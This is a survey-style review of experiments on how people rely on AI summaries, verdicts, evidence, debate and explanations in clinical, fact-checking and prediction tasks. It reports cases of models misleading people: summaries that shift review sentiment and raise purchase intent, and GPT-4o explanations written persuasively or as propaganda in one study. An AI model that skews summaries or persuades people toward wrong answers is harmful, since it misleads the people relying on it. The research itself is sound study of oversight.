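Physicians who used the summary for more of the questions finished sooner. Verma and colleagues treat this as a sign that summaries save time for those who rely on them, but the physicians chose when to use them. If a patient's history was simple and well documented, the summary would be complete and the questions would also be quick to answer. The analysis adjusted for differences between physicians and for practice, but not for differences between patients.

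The same distinction matters for accuracy, which Verma and colleagues report in two ways.

| Comparison | With summary | Without summary |
|---|---|---|
| By access: physicians who had a summary available against those who had none | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| By use: answers taken from the summary against answers from the record | 88.0% | 86.4% |

Accuracy was slightly higher with the record in the first row and with the summary in the second, but both differences are small enough to be chance. The first comparison is fairer because the experimenters decided when a summary was available. In the second, physicians probably used the summary for questions it answered clearly and opened the record for the others. Consistent with this, answers from the summary alone were 88.0% correct, compared with 86.7% of all answers in that condition, which implies that only about 84% were correct when physicians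 opened the record.

Neither row gives an over-reliance rate. Calculating one would require knowing which statements in the summaries were wrong and how often physicians repeated them. Physicians got about one answer in eight wrong even without a summary, so they might be no less accurate using a summary with a few mistakes than searching the notes as usual.

Seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time, and all eight said they were likely to use them. These physicians had just tried the tool, unlike the people who made predictions for Yu and colleagues. Verma and colleagues argue that the test may understate the benefit, because doctors in practice are often interrupted and return to the same record several times a day. They may be right, but the physicians could also be mistaking less effort for less time.

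### Editing a model's draft

Models can also draft the summaries doctors write. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital, using six invented patient records. For each patient, the physicians wrote a discharge summary, which describes the hospital stay, and then a referral to another doctor. Eight physicians edited drafts from an AI tool that used a small Google model to extract facts from the record and fit them into a template. Nine wrote the documents themselves, starting from the same template. Specialists scored the quality of each document without knowing how it was produced.

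| | Discharge summary | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write without AI | About 7.4 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| Difference when editing an AI draft | 59 seconds faster | 53 seconds slower |
| 95% confidence interval | 151 seconds faster to 32 slower | 7 seconds faster to 113 slower |
| Quality of edited AI drafts (out of 10) | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Quality of documents written without AI | 6.9 | 6.8 |
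| Quality of unedited AI drafts | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Neither difference in time was statistically significant. The measured differences almost cancel out, with a net saving of about six seconds per patient across the two documents. Takayama and colleagues also report an analysis in which both differences are significant, but it treats every document as independent even though each physician wrote six of each kind. The analysis that found no significant differences is more trustworthy because it accounts for this.

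Takayama and colleagues think the referrals took longer because doctors' writing styles vary more in referrals, so they had to change more of the standard draft. The order of the tasks could also explain the result, since everyone wrote the referral straight after the summary for the same patient, when they already knew the case. Writing a short document may then take less time than checking a draft, much as with the easy tasks in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

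Unedited drafts were by far the quickest to produce, but their quality scores were 1.8 points lower than those of edited drafts for summaries and 2.7 points lower for referrals, so the doctors couldn't skip the editing. On possible harm to patients, however, unedited drafts scored about as well as the documents that doctors wrote themselves.

Edited drafts also scored higher than documents written without AI, although in the more trustworthy analysis only the difference for referrals was significant. So physicians who edited referrals may have spent extra time and produced a better document as a result. One specialist scored all the documents for each patient, which makes the scores less certain, and the eye department had helped to develop the AI tool. The trial didn't count how many of the drafts' mistakes remained after editing, so there could have been some over-reliance even where the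 overall score was good.

### How a summary can change the decision

The physicians in both trials could compare the model's text with the record. Many readers use a summary because they don't want to open the source, so they can't tell what it has left out.

Omissions and additions in summaries are both common enough to matter. For *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), Schott, Silva and colleagues checked ten summaries by GPT-4o mini, each covering the top five results of a social science literature search. Five were fully correct. The faults in the others included descriptions that the sources didn't support, guesses about how a result related to the search, and, in two cases, missing results. In a separate test, 30 social scientists and students searched with and without such summaries. They found searching less mentally demanding with the summaries, but their overall workload and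 the number of results they opened did not change significantly. One said that a summary they would have to check themselves "feels redundant". Each search lasted ten minutes at most, so the test couldn't show whether the summaries saved time.

A summary can also mislead without stating anything false, by changing the balance between praise and criticism. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, studied this in product reviews and news interviews. They had a language model label each original text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged over all the models they tested, the two labels differed in 26% of cases.

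This can happen in two ways. The first is selection, where a summary can't include everything and may keep more of one side than the other. In one example, a customer praises a Samsung tablet's price, speed and looks, complains about its storage, and returns it. GPT-3.5's summary reduces the praise to a mention of customisation and apps, then lists the storage, connection and battery problems and the return. The sentiment label changed from neutral for the review to negative for the summary.

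The second is position. Many reviews begin with what the customer liked and end with what went wrong, so a summary based mostly on the opening will leave out complaints. To detect this, Alessa and colleagues divided each text into thirds and calculated how similar the summary was to each third. In 10% of cases, the summary was clearly more similar to the first third than to the middle third.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a test of whether summaries that change a review's sentiment affect buying decisions. The researchers picked summaries that had wrongly turned neutral or negative reviews positive, and 70 people read either these summaries or the original reviews, for products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The paper describes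 this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points.

ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If so, 52% is close to an even split and may not mean that half of the readers wanted a product with a poor review. The 84% would mean that people preferred the product to a rival, which is a weaker claim than that they would have bought it at all. In a reply to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues add that the positive summaries raised the price people were willing to pay by only 4.5%. A change of tone may therefore change which of two similar products people choose without making either seem much more valuable.

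The effect of an ordinary summary is also much smaller, because the researchers deliberately chose extreme cases. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports that with each of four models, only about 4% of product reviews went from neutral or negative to positive. If each such change raises purchases by 32 points, the average rise over all reviews is about 1.3 points. Changes in the other direction would reduce it further. The most common change was from positive to neutral, and at least 65% of all changes with each model were towards neutral. UC San Diego's description of the bias as "a positive framing" therefore fits the purchase experiment better than it fits summaries in general.

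Even the 26% is uncertain, because the labelling model makes mistakes. Its labels matched customers' own star ratings for 92% of reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and, independently, 8% of summaries, at least one of the two labels would be wrong about 15% of the time. Three of the four models in the earlier version had similar rates of change on product reviews, between 14.5% and 16%. But the mistakes are probably not independent, since a review that is hard to label probably has a summary that is also hard to label. Many of the changes are therefore likely to be real, though some will be labelling errors.

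One of the paper's reviewers objected that Alessa and colleagues never compared the models with human summarisers, who also have to choose what to emphasise. The tablet example supports the objection, because a customer who returns a product has judged it fairly negatively. Alessa and colleagues replied that nobody could employ enough people to summarise as many reviews as models do, so what matters is whether the models' bias is acceptable. That is a fair answer for a company deciding whether to show summaries at all, but it doesn't establish that a human-written summary would inform a shopper better.

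Instructing Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment of product reviews did not solve the problem. The sentiment label changed in 15.2% of cases with the instruction, compared with 14.5% without it, and the share of summaries that focused on the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. Making the model less likely to use negative words reduced label changes to 13.6%, but raised the share that focused on the beginning from 7.0% to 18.4%.

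## Checking factual claims with AI evidence or AI verdicts

Telling a model to be unbiased did little to make its summaries balanced. Another approach is to have the model find the relevant passages and let the reader decide what they show. Factual claims are a good test of this approach because each one is true or false, and a model can either give a verdict on it, usually with reasons, or supply only the evidence.

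### ChatGPT's explanations against Wikipedia passages

In an early comparison, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool others. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

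Five groups of 16 people took part. The first saw only the claim, and the second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. The third saw a short explanation, including a verdict, by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw arguments for both sides, which are discussed below.

GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, so the experiment compares reading the evidence with reading a model's conclusion from it. GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

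| What people saw | Decision time per claim | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | – | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 2.5 minutes | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 1.0 minutes | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 2.7 minutes | About 77% | 87% | 43% |

(The 77% is calculated from the two columns to its right.)

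People shown the explanation took less than half as long as people shown the paragraphs and were about as accurate overall. But when the explanation was wrong, they followed it 65% of the time. People shown only the claim got 51% of those same claims wrong, so the explanations probably caused about 14 percentage points of this over-reliance.

Showing the paragraphs alongside the explanation took the most time and did not significantly improve accuracy on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. The estimate is rough, because each person saw only four or five such claims. Still, if reading the paragraphs had fully undone the effect of a wrong verdict, accuracy should have been close to the 54% achieved by people who saw only the paragraphs.

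Some people did spot wrong explanations, most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give readers fewer such clues.

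Evidence can also be incomplete, because the search may miss something. The ten paragraphs contained everything needed to judge 81.5% of the claims. For the other claims, both GPT-3.5 and the people who read the paragraphs were less accurate.

### Sending only the doubtful claims to people

If a model is usually right, people may not need to check everything. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini chatbot had given to users. Specially trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then built an AI fact-checker and used its confidence to decide which sentences people should rate. This is called routing, and it works as follows:

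1. The AI splits a sentence into its separate claims, searches the web, selects quotes, explains what they show and rates the sentence as accurate or inaccurate.
2. It does this 50 times. A program discards badly formatted attempts, which leaves about 33.
3. The most common rating becomes the AI's verdict. The share of attempts that gave this rating is the AI's confidence, which ranges from 50% to 100%.
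4. If the confidence is above 62%, the verdict stands. Otherwise several people rate the sentence, and the majority decides.

Under this rule the AI decided 1,638 sentences and people decided 280.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person without AI help | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people without AI help | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences going to people without AI help | 89.3% |
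| AI, with low-confidence sentences going to people who see its evidence | 91.3% |

Routing beat the AI even though people were much less accurate than the AI overall. The reason is that people did better on the sentences they received. Write s for the share of sentences sent to people, h for people's accuracy on those sentences and a for the AI's accuracy on them. Then

accuracy with routing = AI accuracy on all sentences + s × (h − a)

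Here s is 280/1,918, or 14.6%. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, a difference of 10.8 points. Routing the sentences to unaided people therefore adds 14.6% × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, and raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people had the AI's evidence, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, so routing the sentences to them adds about 3.5 points.

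Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report accuracy, which probably inflates the reported accuracy slightly. But a range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

Routing gains nothing if people are no better than the AI on the sentences it is unsure about, because h − a in the formula is then zero or negative. This is roughly what happened in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the DeepMind study. It tested routing on eight sets of questions, including expert-level exams, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a difference that could easily be chance.

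On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it scored 37.7% and unaided people scored 28.4%, so sending all of those questions to people would have reduced accuracy. A perfect router would send people only the questions that they get right and the model gets wrong. These were just 8.9% of the total, and the model's confidence was a poor way to identify them. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The participants were lay people, so experts might have helped more on the exam questions.

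### What to show the people who check

The gain from routing depends on how accurately people rate the hard sentences, so Jain and colleagues tested which kind of AI help improved raters' accuracy most. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72, all of whom could research online. One group had no AI help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, such as search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The results below are for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

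| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It raised accuracy when the AI's verdict would have been right and did not detectably lower it when the verdict would have been wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy more when the AI was right, but lowered it by about 16 points when the AI was wrong.

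Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as that drop in accuracy, comparing raters who had help with raters who had none on the sentences the AI got wrong. They found over-reliance when raters saw a verdict with evidence and reasoning, and when they saw a verdict with only a confidence score. A verdict on its own also lowered accuracy, but not significantly.

Discernment, the gap between how often raters matched the AI's rating when it was right and when it was wrong, was also higher with evidence alone than with verdicts. The gap was about 33 percentage points without help, 43 with evidence alone, and 31 with reasoning and verdicts. The raters given only evidence never saw the AI's rating. Verdicts made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at judging when it was right.

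Lack of effort is unlikely to fully explain why crowdworkers follow a verdict. Jain and colleagues tested whether raters do so because they are paid the same whether or not they are right, by doubling the hourly pay of those who reached 80% accuracy. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

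The benefit of evidence faded in a later round, when the raters had more practice. Unaided accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of that improvement could have come from weaker raters leaving, since anyone in the pool could choose whether to take part. On the 280 hard sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the full output, including the AI's confidence, were right on 70.0% of these sentences, compared with 74.1% for raters without help.

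The 89.3% for routing without help came from the first round, but the 91.3% for routing with evidence in the accuracy table came from a later round open to people who had already taken part. When Jain and colleagues ran both versions in the same round with practised raters, routing scored 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. Much of the apparent two-point gain from evidence may therefore come from practice.

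The ten-group experiment is a fairer comparison because its groups worked at the same time. In it, evidence raised individual accuracy by 6 points on 14.6% of the sentences, or about 0.9 points overall. Routing itself still beat the AI alone by more than two points when practised raters worked without help.

### An article, three paragraphs or a model's support

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared evidence and verdicts in a different task, checking facts that an AI had extracted from documents. The 162 American crowdworkers read about research on threatened animals and judged 15 extracted answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. The answers the AI actually extracted were all correct, so the researchers had the model write plausible wrong ones to bring the share of correct answers to 70% on average.

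One group could open the full article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. The third saw a model's explanation of why the answer was right.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model-written support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
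| Share of answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 74% | 81% | 40% |

Irons and colleagues chart the accuracy on wrong answers without giving the numbers, so the last two rows are approximations calculated from the overall accuracy, the share accepted and the 70:30 split.

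Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but over-reliance differed greatly. People given model-written explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for people given the article and 19% for people given the paragraphs. They also trusted the AI that had extracted the answers more than the other groups did, although they believed a separate system had written the explanations. They did not trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

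The set-up probably exaggerates the problem. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. The model still sometimes produced objections to wrong answers, and participants saw them. A model instructed to give an honest check would probably have produced more objections, and people would then have accepted fewer wrong answers.

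The paragraphs also made people reject more right answers, about 16% compared with 9% for people who had the article. This under-reliance seems to come from answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats to an animal. Three paragraphs may not contain every fact, and people seem to reject what they can't confirm. For simple answers, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups.

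The researchers excluded responses from people who hardly opened the supporting material, so these figures cover only people who looked at it. Over-reliance would probably be higher among people who are given the article or the paragraphs but don't look at them.

A verdict may do less harm when the evidence is easy to open. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people always saw an AI's verdict on a claim and could open two evidence documents on the same page. All but three opened some of the evidence. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Adding a written explanation did not significantly change either figure, but 55% to 57% of people who had one opened all the documents, compared with 83% of people without one.

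The 36% is well below the 57% of wrong verdicts that people followed when Si and colleagues showed them both an explanation and the paragraphs. The response options may account for part of the difference. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who doubted the AI's verdict could choose to do more research instead of using it, while participants in the earlier experiment had to call the claim true or false.

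### When a verdict gives more right answers than evidence

Verdicts do better when the model is right and evidence does better when it is wrong, so the better choice depends on the error share. Suppose a verdict gives people an advantage of g points over evidence when the model is right, and evidence gives them an advantage of l points when it is wrong. The two kinds of help are equally accurate when the error share is

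g / (g + l)

| Experiment | Verdict's advantage when the model is right | Evidence's advantage when the model is wrong | Break-even error share | Actual error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 8 points | 19 points | 30% | 22% |
| Jain and colleagues, low-confidence sentences | 7 points | 19 points | 26% | 40% |
| Irons and colleagues, paragraphs against model-written support | 14 points | 40 points | 26% | 30% |

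These break-even points are close together, partly by luck, since the tasks differed and each estimate is imprecise. But they explain why the experiments' results on overall accuracy seem to conflict. Si and colleagues used a model with an error share slightly below the break-even point and found almost no difference between evidence and verdicts. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the model's error share was well above that point, and overall accuracy was higher with evidence.

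Routing is designed to send people the sentences the AI is more likely to get wrong, so its error rate on those sentences is above the break-even point. The DeepMind fact-checker was wrong on 12% of all sentences but on 40% of those it passed to people. Its verdicts are therefore poor help on the sentences people see, even if they would help on a typical one.

When the AI makes few enough errors that its verdicts help more than evidence does, people may add little by checking those verdicts. The people who saw GPT-3.5's explanations judged about 74% of the claims correctly, but they would have been right on about 78% if they had accepted every verdict.

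The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Someone compiling a medical dataset may think it much worse to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, and should then prefer evidence to verdicts at a lower error share.

### Arguments for both sides

Another way to withhold a verdict is to have the model argue both that the claim is true and that it is false. Si and colleagues showed one group both arguments side by side. On claims where GPT-3.5's single explanation was wrong, this group was 56% accurate, compared with 35% for people who saw only that explanation. Where the single explanation was right, the group shown both arguments was 73% accurate, compared with 87% for those who saw only the explanation.

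Compared with a single explanation, arguments for both sides therefore raised accuracy by 21 points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when it was right. By the same calculation as before, they are better overall only if the model is wrong on more than 40% of claims. It was wrong on 22%, so overall accuracy with arguments for both sides is about 69%, which is lower than with the explanation or the paragraphs.

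Readers lost accuracy on claims that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly because the arguments for the wrong side were persuasive. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The argument against it correctly gave his rank as fifth, but the argument for it repeated that he ranked third, and readers had nothing else on the page to help them choose between the two.

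When GPT-3.5 argued both sides of a claim, it sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side, which helped people. About 27% of the reasons people gave for their decisions were that both arguments supported the same answer. A model that could argue well for either side would remove this clue.

Showing raters a full argument for each of the two ratings did no better in the DeepMind experiment. These raters were right on 64.9% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of unaided raters, whether the AI was right or wrong. They avoided over-reliance, but perhaps only because they ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other kind of help. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue both sides.

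A more recent experiment had more favourable results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology in turns of up to 100 words. People chose an answer, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

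The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, which left more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above guessing. The published percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people. More importantly, the researchers had the single adviser argue for each answer in turn, so it was wrong half the time. That is above the 40% break-even point from the earlier experiment, so arguments for both sides should do better. The result doesn't show that a debate would beat a verdict from a model that is usually right.

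*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that human judges were more accurate with debate (70.1% correct) than with a single adviser.

Showing several possible answers can also work much like a verdict if people take the first one as the model's choice. Xu and colleagues gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions the model answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. On questions it answered wrongly, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not significant. People tended to focus on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

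### What evidence costs in time

Evidence takes longer to use than a verdict but can be quicker than the full source. In the study by Si and colleagues, participants took about a minute and a half longer per claim with the paragraphs than with the explanation. In the study by Irons and colleagues, participants took less than eight seconds longer with the paragraphs than with model-written support, and almost 13 seconds less than with the article. The amount of reading probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Participants in the first had ten Wikipedia paragraphs to read, totaling almost 1,900 words, while those in the second had only three paragraphs.

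Compared with the paragraphs, model-written support would save about eight seconds per answer, or about 13 minutes for every 100 extracted answers. Over those 100 answers, people would accept about 12 more wrong ones, roughly one for each minute saved, but would reject about ten fewer right ones.

In both experiments the researchers prepared all the material in advance, so these times leave out prompting and waiting.

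Jain and colleagues report that every kind of AI help slowed raters down. Search results alone took the longest, and evidence was also among the slower kinds. They chart these times without giving figures in minutes, but their records of completed work give a rough idea. Raters who saw evidence finished 14.8 sentences per hour, or about one every four minutes. Unaided raters in the first round finished 25.2 per hour, but they rated all the sentences, including the easy ones, so the gap overstates how much the evidence slowed raters down.

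Having people rate only the doubtful sentences saves far more time than showing them evidence adds. At those speeds, one person would need about 76 hours to rate all 1,918 sentences without help, and about 19 hours to rate the 280 doubtful ones with evidence.

Some of the most important timing data are missing. Si and colleagues show the time for reading arguments on both sides only in a chart. Irons and colleagues timed only correct judgements, which leaves out every case where someone accepted a wrong answer. Si and colleagues report that people spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones.

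## Explanations attached to an AI prediction

In most of the fact-checking experiments, the model's verdict came with reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the verdict or the reasons persuaded people. Researchers can separate the two effects by showing everyone a prediction and giving only some people an explanation.

### Predicting grades and incomes

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied 320 online participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half used facts such as study time and absences to judge whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. The other half used facts such as age and occupation to judge whether someone earned more than about $108,000 a year. The cases came from real records, so the researchers knew the right answers.

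Every participant saw the facts in a table, along with a prediction by GPT-4o. Its predictions were right for roughly 68% of the students and 74% of the earners. For each task, one group of 40 saw only the prediction, and three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write one group's explanations plainly, another's persuasively, and the third's in a style of propaganda and logical fallacies. In one propaganda explanation, GPT-4o predicted that a student would pass and called any other view "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential". Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

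| Compared with the prediction alone | Plain explanation | Persuasive explanation | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Follow rate | Higher | Higher, but not significantly | No significant difference |
| Discernment (exploratory) | Appears lower | Appears lower | Appears lower |
| Response time (exploratory) | No clear difference | No clear difference | Much slower |
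| People more accurate than the model (exploratory; 30% with the prediction alone) | 31% | 23% | 24% |

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would raise the follow rate and lower accuracy. But the plain explanations raised the follow rate most, and accuracy hardly changed. Perhaps people found the propaganda too crude to believe.

The last three rows come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not committed to in advance. Researchers who try many comparisons will find some differences by chance, so these results are weaker evidence than those in the first two rows. The differences in the last row are not statistically significant. In every group, more than two-thirds of people did no better than they would have by accepting every prediction.

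The response times also leave out much of the decision time. Explanations appeared word by word, and timing started only when the full text and the answer buttons were on the screen. For people who saw only the prediction, timing started as soon as it appeared. About a quarter of the words appeared after a quarter-second pause and the rest without one, so a plain explanation of 190 words took about 12 seconds to appear. People could read and think during those seconds, so a group with explanations could look as fast as the group without them while spending 12 seconds longer on each decision. The delay in the propaganda groups was in addition to this time.

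### Why following the model more did not raise accuracy

GPT-4o was right more often than not, so one might expect people who followed it more to become more accurate. But in a yes-or-no task, each additional wrong prediction that someone follows costs a right answer. With e again standing for the error share,

change in accuracy = (1 − e) × change in follow rate on right predictions − e × change in follow rate on wrong predictions

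Marusich and colleagues show the separate follow rates only in a chart, so this example uses invented numbers. In 100 decisions, the AI's prediction is right 70 times and wrong 30 times.

| | Prediction alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 56 of 70 (80%) | 59 of 70 (84%) |
| Wrong predictions followed | 18 of 30 (60%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Follow rate | 74% | 80% |
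| Discernment | 20 points | 14 points |
| Accuracy | 68% | 68% |

The explanation leads the person to follow six more predictions. Three are right and three are wrong, so the gains and losses cancel out.

When 30% of predictions are wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy cancel exactly only if the follow rate rises about 2.3 times (70/30) as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. Marusich and colleagues report only that it rose at least as much on wrong predictions, and sometimes more. If both rates rose by six points, accuracy would improve by 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 6 = 2.4 points. With 80 people for each kind of explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small, so its results are consistent with either a slight benefit or none.

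A later experiment supports the finding that explanations make wrong predictions more persuasive. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was wrong, its prediction alone reduced their accuracy by 14.6%, and a prediction with a written explanation reduced it by 21.1%. When the AI was right, the explanation improved accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did.

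### Sources and visible contradictions

Many AI tools now add explanations and links to their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw answers from "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links.

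| What people saw | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discernment | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 58 seconds |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 64 seconds |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 79 seconds |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 82 seconds |

(The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.)

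Discernment is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore tended to look more plausible than the right one.

Explanations again made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources alone made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. Adding an explanation to the sources raised the share of wrong answers people followed from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of that reduction.

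But the same explanation raised the follow rate on right answers by 6.5 points. By the break-even formula for verdicts and evidence, sources alone give more correct decisions only if the AI is wrong on more than 6.5 / (6.5 + 8.7), or about 43%, of questions.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When they did, they spent 2.11 minutes on the question instead of 1.08. On questions that Theta got wrong, their accuracy was 37.0%, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and didn't click. People chose when to click, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference. The linked pages were generally accurate, but people who clicked still answered almost two-thirds of these questions incorrectly.

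Some explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People followed a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when the explanation was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore removed the added persuasion of an explanation, but people still followed the wrong answer almost as often as they did with no explanation.

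This comparison is less reliable than the one for sources. The contradictions arose by accident in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have been easier.

### Longer explanations and reasoning traces

People can also miss a contradiction between an argument and its conclusion. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged whether GPT-5 had correctly answered 15 questions based on a test of critical thinking. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning. They divided the answers, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long.

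| Estimated accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| When GPT-5's answer was wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| When GPT-5's answer was right | 71% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may give readers enough reasoning to examine without overwhelming them. The evidence for this is weak. Seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so each length had only two or three, and the medium-length ones may have contained more obvious errors. The researchers also didn't measure reading time, which would have shown whether people skimmed the long answers. The low accuracy on wrong answers is better established, since even the best result is about what people would get by guessing.

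Reasoning models produce far longer explanations, called reasoning traces, by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether traces help people who can't solve a problem themselves. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

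| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
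| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, full traces made people accept more right answers and did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. People told right answers from wrong ones as well with traces as with arguments for and against. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help them tell the difference.

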